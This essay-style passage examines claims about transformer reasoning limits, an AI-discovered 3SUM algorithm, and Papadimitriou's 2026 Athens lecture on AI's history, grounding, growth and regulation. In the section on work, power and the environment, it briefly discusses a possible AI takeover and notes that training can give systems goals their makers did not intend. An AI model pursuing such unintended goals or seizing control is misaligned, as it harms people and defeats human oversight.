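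### The "hard limit" of January 2025 and later tests

A January 2025 article in Quanta Magazine presented the work of Dziri's and Peng's teams as suggesting "a hard limit" to the abilities of language models. It concluded that some compositional problems will always be beyond them, and that a chain of thought merely allows "more sophisticated pattern matching". The first conclusion is right if it means that any given model, allowed a fixed number of steps, will fail on some sufficiently large problem. But the same is true of any computer with limited time and memory, so it is a poor reason to replace transformers. The second conclusion does not follow from the theorems, because in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction the transformer executes an algorithm one step at a time.

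Later models still fail at multiplication, but on longer numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most models could multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without writing any reasoning, though five-digit numbers were still too hard for frontier models without it. In the tests for *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), published in April, frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, and every model failed at 15. The school method needs 225 single-digit products at that length, so even a low error rate per step would make most answers wrong.

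Puzzles show a similar pattern. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on zebra puzzles of size 4 × 5 with five irrelevant clues added. The model solved 42%. GPT-4o mini, which does not have that training, solved 36% of puzzles of size 2 × 3. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), the error rate of a model trained specifically for such puzzles nearly doubled on large ones, to about 22%. Some of those errors were missing or badly formatted answers rather than faulty deductions.

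*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that models reasoning in ordinary text reached their maximum output length on the very largest puzzles. In the paper's alternative approach, a language model translates the clues into a formal problem and a conventional solver solves it. With gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, this approach solved about 85% of a set of puzzles larger than those in the usual benchmark.

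The puzzle tests used mostly small models, so they do not show what the strongest models could do by late 2026. Accuracy still falls as problems grow, but this is weak evidence for a limit in the architecture, because accumulated errors and a cap on output length would have the same effect.

### A transformer's algorithm for 3SUM

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² operations, and for decades nobody found one with a lower exponent. Many results in complexity theory depended on the assumption that none exists, and on a similar assumption about all-pairs shortest paths. That problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ operations.

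*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's language model, discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the operations, even if each operation took only as long as before.

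Both problems reduce to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Existing fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm adapts a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, omitting the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. A month later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of any odd number of terms (*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, 2026).

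Peng and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, that a single attention layer cannot find three numbers in a long list that add up to zero modulo a large number. This is nearly the same task as 3SUM. Yet Claude, which Chen and colleagues list as a decoder-only transformer, found a better algorithm for 3SUM than people had. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns a layer that must process a long list in one pass. To find an algorithm, a model must produce one correct argument of finite length, and it can write down intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and check the outcome.

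The success therefore contradicts none of the 2024 theorems, but it refutes the broader claim that transformers cannot reason through long arguments because they cannot reliably compose functions. It also gives some reason for caution about theorems that rest on unproved assumptions, such as Theorem 3. The new algorithms do not affect that theorem's assumption, the conjecture that L is smaller than NL, but specialists had regarded the problem at the centre of the October result as one of the most reliably hard in their field.

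### Consistency on easy questions

A model that can help settle a research problem may still be unreliable on simple ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model with 97% accuracy will answer all four of a set of independent questions correctly only 89% of the time.

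Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the test only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The scores do show that a model with high accuracy on one try can still be inconsistent, which matters when it has to complete many steps without supervision.

These failures have little to do with the limits on composition. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The five best models also gave at least one correct answer in every family, so they could evidently do the tasks, but not reliably.

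## His 2026 Athens lecture on AI in science and society

On 11 March 2026, Papadimitriou spoke by video link from New York at an event in Athens for the tenth anniversary of diaNEOsis, a Greek think tank. His talk was called "Artificial Intelligence: its History, its Present, and its Uncertain Future". Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, gave the keynote.

The longer written account of the talk is the Archimedes Research Unit's *Christos Papadimitriou Speaks on "Artificial Intelligence"*, in English. diaNEOsis (2026) also issued a press release in Greek. Both mix direct quotation with paraphrase. The grounding argument, the forecast of a slowdown and the phrase "de facto impossible" come from the Archimedes paraphrase, so the wording may not be his.

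The programme of a second event, diaNEOsis's *ΑΙ & Ανθρώπινες Αξίες* ("AI and Human Values", 2026), lists his keynote on 27 May under a similar title, "Artificial Intelligence: its history and our future".

### Why AI succeeded, and why he does not call it a science

Papadimitriou divides the history of AI into five periods. The optimism of the 1950s gave way in the 1970s to failures, lost funding and even ridicule. From 1980 to 1988, expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, did well in the laboratory but proved fragile in practice. Criticism and poor funding returned in the 1990s. He describes the fifth period, which began in 2012, as one of "sudden, unexpected, and unexplainable success".

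He nevertheless offers four reasons for it. Computers became 60% to 70% faster each year for about seventy years, which he attributes to Moore's law. The internet supplied billions of texts and images for training. Visionary researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton refused to give up. Backpropagation, which people had dismissed as "old and tired" after some three decades, became one of the main drivers of AI's growth.

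The figure for speed is about right for the largest machines. Growth of 60% a year over seventy years multiplies speed by about 200 trillion, which is roughly the ratio between today's biggest supercomputers and the first electronic computers, which did a few thousand additions a second. Much of the recent gain comes from running many processors at once, which also suits neural networks.

These reasons explain when AI succeeded better than they explain why. Faster machines and more text made it possible to train very large networks, but they don't explain why a network trained to predict words should also learn to translate or prove theorems. Papadimitriou's list includes backpropagation, which his own brain models don't use, and omits the transformer, although he had published theorems about it two years earlier.

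According to the Archimedes Research Unit, he holds that AI is not a science by Aristotle's definition, which reserves the term for knowledge of causes, of why a thing has to be as it is. In Papadimitriou's words, AI "remains an empirical phenomenon", and there is a "contradiction between empirical triumph and scientific shallowness". In the English account, he also calls AI "one of the greatest inventions of all time", while diaNEOsis quotes him in Greek as calling it one of the greatest discoveries in history. "Discovery" fits his argument better, because people can discover something without understanding it.

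Many successful technologies would have failed Aristotle's test at first. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot explained, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. Parts of AI already have explanations, including Papadimitriou's own theorem about composition and the statistical account of why models invent facts. But his point holds for the larger question, since nobody has a theory that predicts in detail, before training, what a model will be able to do.

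### Grounding and the "stochastic parrot"

Papadimitriou also told the audience that a language model can only guess one word after another while it answers a question. His grounding argument, in the Archimedes paraphrase, is that people associate words with life experiences and personal moments, whereas language models associate them with tens of thousands of other words through statistical correlation. Someone who hears "lemon" may remember a taste, while a model trained only on text has been exposed to the word near others such as "sour", "yellow" and "juice". His simulated brain follows the human pattern by linking each word to areas for vision and movement.

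The account calls this a significant difference but names no task that a model must fail because of it. Text also contains a great deal of second-hand experience. People who are blind from birth learn from conversation that bananas are yellow, and they use colour words sensibly. A defender of the grounding argument can answer that blind people have tied most other words to experience and can use those words to understand the few they have not. A model trained only on text has no words tied to experience.

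At the 2025 Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual meeting of prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists with young researchers, Princeton theoretical computer scientist Sanjeev Arora disputed the related idea that language models are "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the term in 2021. On this view, models memorize and regurgitate their training data without understanding it. Skuse's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* reports that Arora thinks the idea should have been abandoned when GPT-4 arrived in 2023. He argues that current models learn general-purpose skills, go through several complicated stages of training, probably learn in large part from AI-generated text, and can improve themselves.

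One example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics. It attempted each question in a large bank several times, a smaller language model graded the answers, and the correct ones became new training material. AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five. Arora also answered an older objection, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that machines can never match human mathematicians. Gödel's work and later results show that no machine can settle every mathematical question. But humans have also proved only a small part of mathematics, and an AI only has to prove more than they have. Arora expected mathematics to be the first field in which AI becomes superhuman, and the AI proofs of 2026 are evidence for his prediction.

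This is a good answer to the charge of regurgitation, since a system cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. It is a much weaker answer to the grounding argument. A model could prove new theorems about prime numbers and still connect "dog" only with other words. Mathematics also depends less on perception than any other subject, because definitions fix what its terms mean. Training on AI-generated text does not provide grounding either, because it only adds more words.

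Arora's evidence weakens the remark about guessing words. A model still produces its answer one token at a time, but after training like AlphaProof's, its choice of token also reflects which earlier answers were correct. When an automated proof checker judges those answers, the model learns from something other than what people tend to write. One could call this a limited kind of grounding, available only where a program can check the answer.

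Training on images bears more directly on Papadimitriou's argument. A model that learns from pictures as well as text connects "dog" with something other than words, so the contrast in the Archimedes account no longer describes it accurately. But it learns from pictures that people took and often captioned, and current models handle images less reliably than text. Errors in visual perception caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example.

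Acting in the world would also let an AI learn from consequences. A robot that knocks a glass off a table can learn what "fragile" means, then test whether a cup behaves the same way. David Silver of Google DeepMind argued for this kind of learning at the same forum. He wants AI agents to learn from "streams of experience", in which their observations, actions and rewards all come from an environment, and he expects this data to eventually exceed the scale of the internet. But he also described learning from experience as the deep problem of AI and urged young researchers to solve it. Silver and Papadimitriou largely agree about what is missing, although Silver is more hopeful about supplying it.

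Even with cameras and robot arms, a machine would not have "personal moments" if that phrase means memories of its own life. Without such memories, it may understand words differently from a person, but that alone is no reason to expect worse answers.

### The forecast of a slowdown

According to the Archimedes Research Unit, Papadimitriou predicted that in the near future AI will have solved all the problems that are relatively easy for it, and its growth will slow. The real problems, including grounding, will remain unsolved.

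Eight months later, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by merging many benchmarks into one scale, showed no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI (September 2026) reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of the earlier trend. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, and a five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. Within days, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

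This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it does not refute the forecast, which has no date. The index also covers only tasks that people can test and grade. Those may be mostly the "relatively easy" problems, in which case scores could keep rising for some time even if grounding does not improve.

The forecast is hard to test because people can call any problem easy once AI has solved it. Few mathematicians would have called the theorems that AI proved in 2026 easy beforehand. A fair test needs a threshold set in advance, such as half the earlier pace of 14 points a year. At the full pace, the record would reach about 188 in November 2027. If the best score were still below 181 by then, growth would have slowed in roughly the sense he seems to have meant. The cause would also matter, because he expects growth to slow as the easy problems run out, and a shortage of chips or electricity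 could produce the same score.

According to the Archimedes account, Papadimitriou said that nobody can rule out artificial general intelligence, which the account defines as machines that may exceed human performance in every aspect of life. Many people use the term less strictly, for machines that match humans at most intellectual work. He wants people to consider the implications urgently. This is consistent with expecting a slowdown, because an outcome can deserve preparation without being the most likely one. He ended the talk by saying that "the only certain thing regarding artificial intelligence is that there will be uncertainty".

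### Work, power and the environment

The section on society in the Archimedes account mostly lists dangers, without figures or detailed arguments. The dangers include mass unemployment, rising inequality, the concentration of power in a few states and companies, and the possibility that robots will one day take over. In the strongest direct quotation, Papadimitriou says that AI seems to be "a mechanism that produces inequality".

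Neither account of the lecture reports any view of his on education. LiFO's *Ως πού θα φτάσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026) ("How far will artificial intelligence go?") asked twelve Greek academics that June about AI's effects, including those on education, but he was not one of them.

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor who spoke on the panel after him, described one way AI could produce inequality. He expects wages to rise in highly specialized work, and less specialized work to employ more people at lower pay. Inequality would then grow without mass unemployment. Spinellis also said that many companies are giving AI the work of junior staff, which raises the question of who will train future senior staff.

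Concentrated power is the danger that Papadimitriou connects most closely with how companies develop AI. He said that AI has "absorbed the entire scientific heritage of human civilization". According to the Archimedes account, thousands of researchers contributed to AI, and Google, OpenAI, Meta, the United States and China are competing for supremacy. Neither account reports him saying that a few companies are profiting from what a great many people produced, though one might draw that conclusion.

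Two of his colleagues are less worried about a takeover. In a September article by Columbia Engineering (2026), Vishal Misra, the school's vice dean of AI, said that AI agents have no volition and pursue only the goals humans trained them to pursue. Suman Jana, a cybersecurity expert, called recent claims about human extinction "highly speculative" and thought it more plausible that AI would worsen human conflicts through cyberattacks or malicious biological research. Misra's argument is not fully reassuring, because training can give a system goals its makers did not intend, and such a system could do damage whether or not it has a will. Jana's scenario overlaps with Papadimitriou's concern about a few powerful states and companies, since both depend on how people use AI.

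Papadimitriou described two scenarios for AI's effect on the environment. In one, data centres consume enormous amounts of energy and water and make existing problems worse. In the other, AI finds new materials, reduces carbon pollution and uses energy more efficiently, becoming the "magical human creation" that solves the problem. The account does not include his view on which is more likely.

The Greek public leans towards the hopeful scenario. In a poll of 1,103 people for diaNEOsis (2026) from 4 to 9 May, 55% thought AI would make up for its energy use by solving major global problems, and 37% thought it would burden the environment further. The poll measures only what people expect. Both scenarios could come true at different times, because data centres use power and water now, while most of the savings depend on discoveries that have yet to happen.

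### Whether regulation is possible

In the Archimedes Research Unit's summary, he considers legal regulation necessary but "de facto impossible under the present conditions". diaNEOsis quotes him making a milder claim, that regulation is necessary but fierce and accelerating competition between gigantic companies and states leaves no room for a calm, collective and democratic approach. Lawmakers could still pass rules in those conditions, though perhaps hurried or weak ones.

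He borrowed a line from the Greek poet Cavafy to say that humanity is developing AI "with no consideration, no pity, no shame". The line opens "Walls", a poem whose speaker finds himself shut in by walls he never noticed anyone building.

Taken literally, "de facto impossible" was already wrong in Greece when he spoke, because the European Union's AI Act had come into force on 1 August 2024. According to a diaNEOsis overview of AI law and ethics (2026), the Act's provisions take effect in stages, beginning with bans on certain practices and a duty to promote AI literacy. Most of the rest was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

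Later events give his view some support. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to make compliance easier, and these became law six days before the August deadline. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. But the same amendments added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. The European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that this ban had taken effect.

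Public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle, at least in Greece. In the May poll, eight in ten people favoured stricter regulation of AI, and nine in ten wanted compulsory labels on images and videos made with it.

His claim is more convincing if it is about global rules. The AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU, but it cannot stop the United States and China from racing each other. According to the Archimedes account, there are efforts to coordinate worldwide on nuclear power and climate change, but not on AI. The nuclear example suggests that even rivals can coordinate, and that they can do so late. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War and 23 years after the first atomic bomb.
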